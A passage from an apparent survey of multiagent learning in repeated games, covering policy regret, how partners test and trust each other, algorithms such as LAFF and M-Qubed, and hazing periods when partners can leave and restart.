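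Against a learner that keeps switching actions, the partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current one. It plays at random for that long and only then starts to match. The learner nearly always switches before the matching starts, so it sees only random play and averages about 1/N. It would have earned 1 by staying with *any* action, because the partner always forgives eventually.

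Some learners settle with some probability and otherwise keep switching. Loftin and Oliehoek pair such a learner with whichever partner harms it more, and the formula above comes from the mix of settling and switching that leaves the learner best off.

This theorem doesn't directly cover a cautious start in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two actions, the formula gives a shortfall of zero. Only the argument about learners that never stop switching still works, with a shortfall of nearly 1/2 in the two-action matching game. The partner also has to know the learner's algorithm in detail, which no ordinary partner does.

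It may be that no computer program can carry out the partner's strategy, because if the learner might never settle, the partner could be left waiting for a calculation that never finishes. The general theorem therefore holds only if uncomputable strategies are allowed. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

One suggested alternative is to assume that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For example, a partner might choose the simplest strategy among those that do best given its beliefs. A partner certain that the agent will always make the same move gains nothing from a complicated threat like grim trigger. This assumption wouldn't rule out grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because a partner unsure of the agent can use the threat to deter defection. In laboratory games, grim trigger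 is among the strategies that people choose most often.

### Why ordinary regret misses the damage

Researchers in machine learning often judge an algorithm by its regret, the reward a benchmark would have earned minus the reward the algorithm earned. The usual version, external regret, compares the agent's total with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the partner. This makes sense for weather forecasts, since the weather doesn't react to the forecaster. In a repeated game, external regret doesn't account for how the partner's moves would have changed if the agent had behaved differently.

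In the running example, external regret is a quarter of the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated, whoever the partner is. De Farias and Megiddo point out that an algorithm must defect in almost every round to keep this regret small.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose *policy regret* instead. It compares the agent's total with what the agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given how the partner would have reacted. The figures below are for games of 100 rounds.

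| Agent | Partner | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Defects 10 times, then cooperates | Tit-for-tat | 70 | 22.5 | 5 |
| Defects 10 times, then cooperates | Grim trigger | 3.25 | 22.5 | 71.75 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 25.75 | 0 | 49.25 |

External regret gives a perfect score to the agent that always defects and the worst score in the table to the one that always cooperates. It also can't distinguish a cautious start that tit-for-tat forgives from one that grim trigger punishes forever. Policy regret does distinguish them, and with these two partners it equals the loss used to calculate the lost share.

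Arora and colleagues show that no algorithm can keep policy regret small against every opponent. Their counterexample is an opponent even harsher than grim trigger. This opponent picks an action that the algorithm plays in round 1 with some positive probability p. If the algorithm plays it, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round. The algorithm loses p per round on average, while always playing a different action would have lost nothing. External regret is zero, because the algorithm's later actions do not affect its losses.

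They also show that learning is possible if the opponent responds only to the agent's last m actions. The algorithm plays the same action for a block of L rounds and learns only from the block's average. Since only the first m rounds of a block can reflect earlier behaviour, the policy regret over n rounds is at most

L·Reg(n/L) + nm/L + L,

where Reg(J) is the external regret that the underlying algorithm guarantees over J rounds. If Reg(J) = √J and m = 1, blocks of 10 rounds give a bound of 0.21 per round in a game of 1,000 rounds. In a game of a million rounds, blocks of 100 give 0.02.

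*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. In its example, a player earns 1/2 for repeating the action it used in the last two rounds, and 1 for switching after two identical actions. If its last two actions differ, it earns 0 whatever it does. The player does best by never switching, but external regret then counts a missed gain of 1/2 in every round. The conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and barely depend on the last few moves. This condition excludes tit-for-tat, which depends entirely on the last move.

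### Short memory is not forgiveness

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) study a more demanding measure, *repeated policy regret*. Its benchmark can respond to the history of play and change over time, and the opponents react to it. Liu and colleagues ask when this regret can be sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it becomes negligible per round.

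Sublinear regret is provably impossible in general unless the benchmark changes slowly and both the benchmark and the opponent have imperfect recall. A player with perfect recall can respond differently to every possible history.

Without a limit on its memory, the benchmark would be unbeatable. If an opponent chooses heads or tails each round, always picking the side the agent is less likely to guess, the agent is wrong at least half the time. A benchmark that uses the whole history can set a separate answer for each round, so it can be right every time.

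To prove that the opponent must be forgiving, Liu and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs, once rescaled, are those of the running example. The opponent has two extra moves, which it uses only in round 1. In round 2, it copies the agent's first move if it opened with one of them and does the opposite if it opened with the other. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move forever. Knowing the agent's algorithm, it chooses its opening so that it has at least a 50% chance of defecting for the rest of the game. The agent then falls at least 1/8 per round behind the best constant action.

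This opponent needs to remember only the previous round, because its own last move carries forward what it needs from earlier rounds. Grim trigger can do the same by cooperating in round 1 and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the previous round. After the agent defects once, grim trigger's own defections keep the punishment going, so it can punish forever with one round of memory. The positive result of Arora, Dekel and Tewari doesn't apply to it, because they measure memory only by the *agent's* past actions.

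Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. If two histories agree in their last L rounds, the probability of any move may differ between them only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, for some constant γ below 1. If the benchmark also changes slowly and the agent can solve a hard optimization problem exactly, the agent can achieve sublinear regret.

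The condition is strict enough to exclude even tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating is 0 or 1 depending on the agent's last move. A softened version that cooperates with probability 90% after cooperation and 10% after defection satisfies the condition with γ = 8/9. But one of the more practical algorithms, which minimizes a simplified version of the regret, requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The agent's last move can then change the partner's probability of cooperating by at most 1/15, and earlier moves matter far less. This is well below the 1/3 needed to make cooperation worthwhile in the running example, so the best policy with such partners is to defect.

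Another of their algorithms allows opponents to react more strongly, but requires them to have limited memory, change their strategies slowly and keep a minimum probability of making every move. A one-round grim trigger that makes the wrong move 1% of the time meets these conditions. If the agent keeps cooperating, the partner ends its punishment by cooperating accidentally after 100 rounds on average. But the partner also starts a new punishment by defecting accidentally after about 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0.375 per round instead of 0.75. In a long enough game, a cautious start loses a negligible share of this lower payoff.

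## How long does it take to tell whom to trust, and what can mislead the test?

Even with a partner that forgives quickly, a cautious start loses little only if the agent soon learns that it can cooperate with its partner. How soon it learns this depends on how differently good and bad partners behave and on what the agent does while watching them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose that, while the agent cooperates, reciprocators cooperate in 95% of rounds and defectors in 5%. A cooperative move is then 19 times as likely from a reciprocator as from a defector, so each one multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by 19. If the agent starts with even odds, they rise to 361 to 1 after two cooperative moves and 6,859 to 1 after three, well past the 999 to 1 at which the agent would be wrong about one such partner in a thousand.

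Now suppose reciprocators cooperate in 60% of rounds and defectors in 50%. A cooperative move multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and a defection multiplies them by 0.8. With a reciprocator, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round. It has to reach ln 999 ≈ 6.9, which takes about 340 rounds. In the table below, the last column gives what the agent loses by cooperating throughout the test with a partner that turns out to be a defector.

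| Reciprocators cooperate | Defectors cooperate | Average rounds to reach 999 to 1 | Loss to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 67% | 33% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 340 | 85 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,380 | 345 |

Halving a small difference makes the test about four times as long. The rarity of good partners affects its length much less. If only one partner in a hundred is a reciprocator, the agent needs four cooperative moves instead of three in the easy case, and about 570 rounds instead of 340 in the hard one.

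Some small differences in how a partner responds aren't worth detecting. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating in return by more than a third. If a partner cooperates 60% of the time after cooperation and 50% after defection, the agent's best choice is still to defect, so it loses nothing by mistaking that partner for a defector.

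### Why the agent has to probe

These figures assume that the agent cooperates during the test. If it defects, tit-for-tat defects too. Suppose tit-for-tat and always-defect both make the wrong move 5% of the time. If the partner cooperates on the first move, the odds that it is playing tit-for-tat rise to 19 to 1. From round 2 on, both kinds of partner defect 95% of the time, so the odds are, on average, no better after a hundred rounds of defection than after one. The agent therefore learns no more about which of the two it faces from a ten-round cautious start than from a one-round start, and if the partner is tit-for-tat, the agent loses about 3.8 more units of reward. If the reciprocator also opens with a defection, the agent learns nothing from the first round either.

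To learn more, the agent has to cooperate and watch the reply. Suppose both players have been defecting, and the agent cooperates once as a probe with r rounds left afterward. The probe lowers its payoff by P−S = 1/4 in that round. If the partner is tit-for-tat, cooperation then raises the agent's payoff by R−P = 1/2 in each remaining round. The probe is worthwhile if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/(2r), so the agent doesn't need strong evidence before trying it when many rounds remain. The threshold is one in 200 with 100 rounds left and one in 20,000 with 10,000 left.

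With noise, tit-for-tat fails to reply to a probe 5% of the time, so one unanswered probe doesn't prove that the partner is a defector. If the agent starts from even odds with 10,000 rounds left, it should probe about four times before giving up. Against a defector, it loses 1 unit by doing so. An agent with a strict safety guarantee may be unable to probe even once unless its partner has already given it something to risk.

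### Three standards and four algorithms

*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) summarizes three standards that Powers and Shoham proposed for learning in repeated games. With partners from a chosen target class, the learner should come close to the best possible payoff. With a copy of itself, it should come close to an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. With anyone else, it should come close to its security value. The first standard has to be limited to a target class because, as *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) points out, an algorithm that fully exploits one class of partners leaves itself open to exploitation by another.

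Manipulator, Powers and Shoham's algorithm, starts by leading. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) says that it works out a fair compromise, plays its part for a set number of rounds and continues if the partner plays along. Otherwise it learns to respond to the partner, and if that earns less than the security value, it plays safe. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) describes a greedier opening, in which Manipulator picks the strategy that earns it the most from a partner that responds optimally.

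CMLeS, by Chakraborty and Stone, assumes that the partner's next move depends only on the last K rounds, for some unknown K up to a fixed maximum. It keeps a model for each possible K, chooses the shortest memory that predicts as well as the longer ones, and learns the best response. If no model fits, it plays a safe strategy. To identify K reliably, it needs (8/ψ²) ln(4/ρ) visits to every possible K-round history, where ψ measures how badly a shorter memory fits and ρ is a small error probability. For tit-for-tat with 5% errors, ψ is 0.45. With ρ = 0.01, that means about 240 visits to each of four histories, or 950 rounds in total. An agent that already knows how the two kinds of partner behave needs three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of CMLeS converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which is mutual defection, so they lose two thirds of the attainable reward however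 long they play.

Crandall and Goodrich's M-Qubed starts optimistically, valuing every move as if the highest payoff would follow forever, so it tries cooperation early. It also tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below the security value. As this shortfall approaches a fixed tolerance, M-Qubed plays safe more often. It does so 0.1% of the time when it has used up half the tolerance, 35% at nine tenths, and always once the tolerance is gone. This bounds its expected total loss against any opponent, but it also means that M-Qubed never responds to a partner who starts cooperating after that. In tournaments of 300,000 rounds per pairing, they found that M-Qubed had the best average of 17 algorithms over twelve games. It also came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but averaged only 0.301, where mutual cooperation paid 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2.

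S++ switches between strategies that lead the partner and strategies that follow it. DiGiovanni and Tewari credit it with strong results, but note that it rewards partners who insist on unfair terms, because it will follow them.

### Evidence from other players' games

An agent can avoid some probing if it has records of how its future partners play with each other. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies a population whose members all keep their external regret low and whose pairs reach payoffs close to an efficient equilibrium. An outsider can't work out how to behave from these two properties alone. The members might, for example, open with a handshake, a sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants. With two options per round, an outsider has a 1 in 32 chance of guessing a five-move handshake.

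The proposed strategy is to *imitate, then commit*. The agent copies the population's recorded behaviour for the opening rounds, until play is close to an efficient outcome. It then commits to a fixed strategy, chosen so that a partner who responds well to it does about as well as before. In the Stag Hunt, the agent would copy the population's opening and then hunt the stag in every round. A partner with low regret has to join in, because hunting the stag is now its best reply.

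The number of recorded games the agent needs grows exponentially with the length of the opening, but not with the length of the whole game. With two moves, two types of player and a five-round opening, it takes about 36 million recorded games to bring the bound on the imitation error down to 0.1. By the same formula, imitating all of a 100-round game would take at least 10^60. The result doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Loftin and colleagues define successful cooperation by the equilibria of a single round, and the only equilibrium of a single round of that game is mutual defection.

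### LAFF: testing one hypothesis after another

M-Qubed's bound limits how far the agent can fall below its security value, but not how far it can fall short of what a cooperative partner would have let it earn. DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), comes with a limit on its regret in games of finite length. It has to cope with three classes of partner:

- *Bounded-memory* partners follow a fixed rule that depends only on the last K rounds and always gives every move some chance. Strict tit-for-tat and grim trigger therefore don't qualify, but versions that make occasional mistakes do.
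- *Followers* learn the best response to any agent that settles on a fixed rule, provided that this response earns them at least what they consider fair.
- *Adversarial* partners may do anything.

LAFF has four sub-algorithms, or experts, and tries them in order of how much each could earn with the partner it suits best. The table describes each expert in terms of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example.

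| Order | Expert | How it plays | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Learns the best reply by trial and error | about 0.92 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Defects in about two rounds out of three, and punishes any defection | about 0.92 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | As in step 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Plays tit-for-tat | 0.75 |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | As in step 1 | 0.25 |
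| 6 | Conditional Maximin | Always defects | none |

The Bully Leader's target is the most an agent can demand if it can punish for many rounds, since the partner must get slightly more than 1/4. The Egalitarian Leader cooperates as long as the partner does and otherwise uses the mildest punishment that works. With these payoffs, one round of punishment is enough, so the strategy is exactly tit-for-tat.

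After each block of rounds, LAFF compares the current expert's average reward with that expert's target, minus an allowance for bad luck and slow learning. If the average is lower, LAFF switches to the next expert. The allowance shrinks the longer an expert is in use, so a few bad rounds at the beginning don't make LAFF drop it. LAFF plays safe only after trying the other experts, whereas a cautious start plays safe first.

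DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret over n rounds grows no faster than n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best possible reply to a bounded-memory partner, the bully or fair payoff with a follower, and the security value with an adversary. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share lost is at most n^(−1/3), which is 10% at 1,000 rounds and 1% at a million.

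However, the constants in the bound are large. Even with a memory of one round, LAFF must distinguish 64 situations, because it also tracks the random signals players use to coordinate. The bound contains the cube root of the product of the number of situations, the number of moves and a logarithm. For a million rounds and a failure parameter of 1%, this factor is about 16, so the guaranteed limit on the loss is closer to 16% than to 1%. At 1,000 rounds, the bound is larger than the highest possible payoff, so it guarantees nothing.

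The guarantee also covers a bounded-memory partner only if the best reply to that partner earns at least a fairness threshold chosen by the designer. Tit-for-tat with 5% errors gives a steady cooperator 0.7125 per round, just below the fair payoff of 0.75. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.75 therefore loses the guarantee for every error-prone version of tit-for-tat.

In simulations of 200,000 rounds, LAFF's regret levelled off in most of eleven games. In three, it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, both with a follower and with a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, so the share of payoff lost did not shrink. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that the cause is the switching test, which they had tuned on four other games and whose allowance depends on quantities the agent doesn't know.

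An agent that knows its partner is either tit-for-tat or a defector can tell which with a few probes, and its loss barely grows with n. LAFF has to spend far more of the game testing because it must also be ready for bullies, learners and arbitrary adversaries.

### When the test is too strict

Noise can make a good partner look bad, especially if the partner is still learning and sometimes tries defecting. A designer might respond by making the agent more risk-averse. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire, because cooperation is the option whose payoff depends most on the partner.

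The running Stag Hunt shows the effect. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the payoff from hunting the stag has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)), and the payoff from hunting the hare has half that. An agent that cares only about its average payoff hunts the stag when q is above 50%. If it subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation from each average, it needs q to be above 60%, so it cooperates with fewer partners.

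The "price of paranoia" is the joint payoff when players cooperate divided by their joint payoff when they protect their security values. It is 3 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example and 4 in the Stag Hunt. These values match the losses from permanent defection, which are two thirds and three quarters of the cooperative payoff.

Ganguly and colleagues also trained agents in a Stag Hunt with a partner whose strategy changed at random every round. With a standard learning algorithm, the agent hunted the stag about 63% of the time, and the pair's welfare ratio was 47% of the best possible joint payoff. The researchers' own algorithm adjusts how strongly the agent learns from its stag hunts when the partner is unpredictable. At one setting, the agent hunted the stag more than 92% of the time and the pair obtained 54% of the best joint payoff. At the opposite setting, the agent hunted the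 stag about 10% of the time and the pair obtained 24%.

The experiment shows how much a learner's treatment of uncertainty can matter, but it is a poor guide to which way to adjust it. Positive values of the key parameter are called risk-averse in the theory but risk-seeking in the main experiment. In a further test, cooperation reportedly fell to about 50% under heavy noise at the same value that did best in the main experiment. The partner also ignored the agent's behaviour, so the results don't measure how much a cautious agent loses with a partner who would have reciprocated.

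### Partners that wait to be trusted

If a partner plays exactly like tit-for-tat for 1,000 rounds and then defects, no evidence from those rounds can distinguish it from a real tit-for-tat player. Each of its moves is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds don't change until it defects.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies such partners in a simulated population where more successful strategies spread by imitation. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff, as when a customer has to verify a bill. *Trusting cooperators* play tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. After that they cooperate and check the partner's move with only probability p in each round. *Trust-based defectors* behave well until they reach the same threshold and then always defect.

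If checks happen in a fraction p of rounds, a trusting cooperator in a long game is exploited for about 1/p rounds before it notices. With the running payoffs, it loses 1/(4p) in those rounds relative to mutual defection and gains 1.5 in the three good rounds, so it comes out ahead if p is above 1/6. Overall, it gains 0.5 with checks in a quarter of rounds and loses 1 with checks in a tenth.

Trusting cooperators were the most common strategy in the simulations when checking reduced payoffs slightly or moderately and games lasted 50 rounds. In games averaging 20 rounds with very high stakes, trust-based defectors took over. Longer games protected the cooperators because they gained more from working with each other than they lost in a few rounds of betrayal. Han and colleagues also found that checking too seldom could reduce cooperation across the population by letting trust-based defectors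 spread.

If the agent sees every move and retaliates permanently, a self-interested partner has little reason to betray it early. Betrayal gains the partner T−R = 1/4 once and loses it R−P = 1/2 in every later round, so with equal stakes the partner benefits from betrayal only in the last round. But if a round has unusually high stakes and m ordinary rounds follow it, the partner benefits from betrayal when those stakes are more than 2m times the usual ones. A partner can therefore cooperate honestly in every low-stakes test and still have good reason to defect when the stakes are high enough.

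A risk budget limits the damage from a betrayal even if the agent can't predict it. With a ceiling of 1, like the one in ARCTIC, an agent can cooperate fully with a traitor for at most four ordinary rounds. In a round with 100 times the usual stakes, the agent can cooperate with a probability of at most 4%. But this protection also means that an honest partner who has cooperated for years will probably see the agent defect in the most important round of the game.

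### Partners that offer unfair terms

A bully openly makes an unfair offer and relies on the agent to accept, because accepting is the agent's best reply. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the example of Chicken, a game in which each player can yield or insist. If both yield, each gets 0.5. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. If both insist, they get nothing. Taking turns insisting would give each an average of 0.625, but if one player always insists, a well-behaved learner yields and gets only 0.25 while the bully gets 1.

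LAFF's Conditional Follower checks whether its average payoff stays close to the fairness threshold. If it doesn't, LAFF switches to the Egalitarian Leader, which in Chicken insists in a random half of the rounds. The bully's average payoff then drops to 0.5, less than it would have earned by taking turns. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, such a partner can't do better than the fair payoff in the long run if the agent can enforce a fair solution. LAFF can detect small amounts of unfairness only in long games.

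Refusing also halves the agent's own average with this partner, from 0.25 to 0.125 in this example, and a longer game doesn't reduce the share it loses. Refusing makes sense only if it influences which strategies other people choose for their agents.

The formal guarantee applies to partners that would earn more than their fair share even if the agent played safe. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such partners, because an agent that plays safe there leaves its partner with at most 1/4, but the same reasoning works. Suppose a bullying partner cooperates 40% of the time after the agent cooperates and never after it defects. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 0.3 per round and the partner earns 0.9. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, cooperation soon dies out and each earns 0.25. Switching from always cooperating to tit-for-tat therefore lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05 per round and the partner's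 by 0.65.

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested the deterrent in a tournament among eight algorithms. Averaged over the eleven games, a bully earned 0.85 to 0.91 per round with a simple learner, depending on which side it played, but only 0.61 with LAFF. But LAFF also earned about a fifth less with the bully than the simple learner did. Among the eight algorithms, the best reply to LAFF was LAFF itself, though M-Qubed came within 0.02. Unfortunately, a bully paired with a learner that gives in was also stable, since neither side could gain by switching. If both users choose bullies, hoping to face such a learner, each earns less than 0.5.

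### A last round that everyone knows about

Backward induction, the argument from a known last round back to the first, implies defection in every round only if each player is certain that the other is rational and selfish. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) model a game in which one player thinks there is a small probability that the other is committed to tit-for-tat. The number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that depends on this probability but not on the length of the game. This holds in every sequential equilibrium, which roughly means that the players act rationally on consistent beliefs after any history.

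A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose m rounds remain, and a player believes with probability q that the partner is tit-for-tat and otherwise will always defect. The player can cooperate until the partner defects, or defect throughout. With tit-for-tat, cooperating earns m/2 − 3/4 more. With a defector, it earns 1/4 less. Cooperating is therefore better when

m > 1 + 1/(2q).

For q = 1%, that means more than 51 rounds. If both players defected in the last 51 rounds, each would lose 25.5, which is 34% of the attainable reward in a 100-round game but only 0.34% in a 10,000-round game. A selfish player also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish.

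A cautious start can end cooperation by revealing that the agent is selfish. Suppose everyone knows that the partner is selfish, but the partner thinks the agent might be committed to tit-for-tat. If the agent opens with a defection, the partner learns that the agent isn't playing tit-for-tat. Each player is then certain that the other is selfish, so by backward induction both defect for the rest of the game. The agent loses about two thirds of the attainable reward, as it would with grim trigger, although here the partner defects because it has no reason to cooperate, rather than to punish the agent. An opening defection would do less harm if the partner thought the agent might be committed to a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting, because the defection would then no longer prove that the agent is selfish.

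## What changes when partners can leave and start again with someone else?

So far, an agent that betrayed its partner had to keep playing with that partner. In many real settings, it could leave. A worker can shirk, quit and find an employer who has heard nothing about it, and a borrower can default and move to another city. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) model a large population in which two players stay together only as long as both want to. After a break-up, each gets a random new partner who knows nothing about its past.

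Suppose players can leave and find new partners, and everyone cooperates from the first round. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3/4, P = 1/4, S = 0, T = 1), a player who stays and cooperates earns 3/4 per round. A player who defects, leaves and repeats this with each new partner earns 1 per round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger don't deter this, because the defector leaves before the partner can retaliate. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that a population in which everyone starts by cooperating is never in equilibrium, meaning some player can always gain by changing strategy.

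Early defection can solve this problem. If every new partnership has to begin with a few poor rounds, known as a hazing period, a player who cheats and leaves must go through them again. The lost payoff therefore makes cooperation possible, whereas in the earlier sections it was an unwanted side effect of protecting an agent from an unknown partner.

### A game with three actions

In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) use a game with one way to defect, D, and two levels of cooperation, C1 and C2.

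| | Partner plays D | Partner plays C1 | Partner plays C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays D | 4, 4 | 11, 0 | 14, 0 |
| Agent plays C1 | 0, 11 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Agent plays C2 | 0, 14 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

All players follow the same plan and leave any partner who departs from it. If the plan is D, then C1, then C2 in every later round, they earn 4, then 5, then 8 per round. A patient player compares that 8 per round with the average it could earn by cheating at the same point in every partnership.

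| Plan | Cheat in round | Payoffs in each partnership | Average | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, C2, … | 1 | 11 | 11 | Yes |
| D, C2, C2, … | 2 | 4, 14 | 9 | Yes |
| D, C1, C2, C2, … | 2 | 4, 11 | 7.5 | No |
| D, C1, C2, C2, … | 3 | 4, 5, 14 | 7.67 | No |
| D, D, C2, C2, … | 3 | 4, 4, 14 | 7.33 | No |

The first two plans fail because a player who cheats loses too little by starting over. Under D, C1, C2, a player who cheats gains 14 − 8 = 6, then loses 4 + 3 = 7 in the opening rounds of the next partnership. Waiting longer before cheating brings the player's average closer to 8 but never above it. Starting with D twice also deters cheating, but players then lose 8 instead of 7 in each new partnership.

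Berker and Conitzer prove that the best stable plan always consists of a hazing period followed by one constant payoff. If the players are patient enough, that payoff is the best they can get by choosing the same action. Once the hazing lowers payoffs enough to deter cheating, it deters cheating in every later round too, so further low-payoff rounds are a waste. A harsher punishment wouldn't help, because the partner would leave to escape it.

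### How much hazing is enough?

Let G be the constant payoff that follows the hazing, pᵢ the planned payoff in round i, and p*ₜ the most a player can get by cheating in round t. For very patient players, Berker and Conitzer show that a plan is stable if and only if, in every round t,

(G − p₁) + (G − p₂) + … + (G − pₜ₋₁) > p*ₜ − G.

The left side is the payoff the player has already lost to hazing and would lose again with a new partner. The right side is what the player gains over G by cheating now. The left side must be strictly larger because the gain comes before the loss, so even a slightly impatient player would cheat if the two were equal.

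In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hazing period of k rounds of mutual defection deters cheating only if k(R−P) > T−R. One round is enough in the running example, because it lowers a player's payoff by 1/2 and cheating gains only 1/4. A player who cheats in every second round averages 5/8, compared with 3/4 for steady cooperation. With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player loses 2 in one round of hazing and gains 2 by cheating, so two rounds are necessary. The Stag Hunt needs no hazing, because nobody gains by betraying a cooperator.

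Less patient players may need more. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, derive a condition that includes the discount factor δ:

(R−P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) > T−R.

In the running example, one round of hazing is enough if δ is above 1/2, and two are enough at δ = 0.4. No hazing period is long enough if δ is 1/3 or lower, which is also the threshold for cooperating with grim trigger when nobody can leave. If the players are patient but chance ends each partnership with probability ε per round, cooperation requires ε < (R−P)/(T−P), which is 2/3 here, so the average partnership must last more than a round and a half.

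In games with many actions, finding the hazing period in which players give up the least is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such game, although Berker and Conitzer's programs were fast in practice. The best hazing period can get harsher from one round to the next. In one of their examples, players give up 5 in the first round and 6 in the second, for a total of 11, while under the best plan that never gets harsher they give up 15.

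A hazing period does not replace the protections in earlier sections. An agent still learns nothing about its partner from mutual defection, and a perfectly safe agent gains nothing from it that it could then risk. To follow the plan with its first partner, the agent has to risk losing P−S = 1/4 when it first cooperates.

### The length of each partnership

The temptation determines how much hazing is necessary. In the running example, the loss from starting a new partnership has to exceed 1/4, and one round of mutual defection creates a loss of 1/2. Players who can cooperate partially might get closer to 1/4, but they can't go below it. This fixed loss becomes a negligible share of the payoff from a long partnership, but it can never be zero, because players would then gain by cheating.

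Suppose partnerships last L rounds on average and are equally likely to end after any round. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's formula for the average payoff gives the same lost share as in open-ended games, (1−δᵏ)(R−P)/R, with δ = 1−1/L. Since (R−P)/R is 2/3 both in the running example and with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the figures below apply to both, and the lost share is about 2k/(3L) when L is much larger than k.

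| Average partnership (L) | One hazing round | Two hazing rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 6.7% | 13% |
| 100 rounds | 0.67% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.067% | 0.13% |

In the formula, the loss depends on how long an agent stays with each partner, not on how many rounds it plays in total. An agent that plays a million rounds in partnerships of about ten rounds each loses 6.7% with one hazing round, the same as an agent that stops after a few such partnerships. A designer therefore can't conclude that the loss will be negligible just because they expect the agent to be in use for years.

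### Why don't new partners agree to skip the hazing?

In *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, Kranton (1996) calls the reduced payoff at the start a "bond". Simple strategies that use such bonds achieve the best level of cooperation possible when anyone can start again with a new partner. But two players who have just met may want to skip the bond, as long as everybody else still demands it.

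In the running example, suppose everyone else hazes for one round. If two new partners skip the hazing and cooperate at once, each gains 1/2. Neither has a reason to cheat, because a cheater gains 1/4 but then loses 1/2 to hazing with the next partner. If every pair skips the hazing, however, a cheater loses nothing by starting over, so cheating is once again worthwhile.

Ghosh and Ray (2023) offer a solution to this problem in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, which builds on their 1996 model. In their model, partners choose how much to cooperate, and more cooperation creates more value but also more temptation to cheat. Anyone can easily find a new partner, and nobody knows what a new partner has done before. Some players are cheats who always take the short-term gain. Two farsighted players who have just met therefore have their own reason to start with a little cooperation,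 because each wants to find out whether the other is a cheat without risking much. Ghosh and Ray compare this with a lender who gives a new client a small "testing loan".

In a version of the running example, players can exchange part of the good. Compared with mutual defection, a full exchange in the first round gains a player 1/2 with a good partner and loses 1/4 to a cheat. A tiny exchange reduces both amounts but still reveals the cheat. A pair therefore prefers to start small if more than two thirds of the available partners are cheats.

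Cheats are overrepresented among players looking for a partner because good partners stop looking when they find each other, while cheats keep coming back. Suppose two good partners stay together for 100 rounds on average, and cheats move on after every round. If cheats make up 6% of the population, they make up about two thirds of those looking. Someone who leaves a good partner then needs about three attempts to find another, which is itself a strong deterrent to cheating.

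Ghosh and Ray prove that if there are enough cheats for such an arrangement to exist, letting each pair choose its own best start doesn't reduce what the population can achieve. Kranton likewise finds that players no longer want to skip the bond if they are uncertain enough about how much a new partner values the future.

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, discussed earlier for its growing stakes, also relies on uncertainty about the partner. But Ghosh and Ray point out that Watson takes the payoff from leaving as given. In their model and Kranton's, that payoff depends on how everyone else treats newcomers. Watson's result can therefore explain why two partners start small, but not why leaving makes a player worse off.

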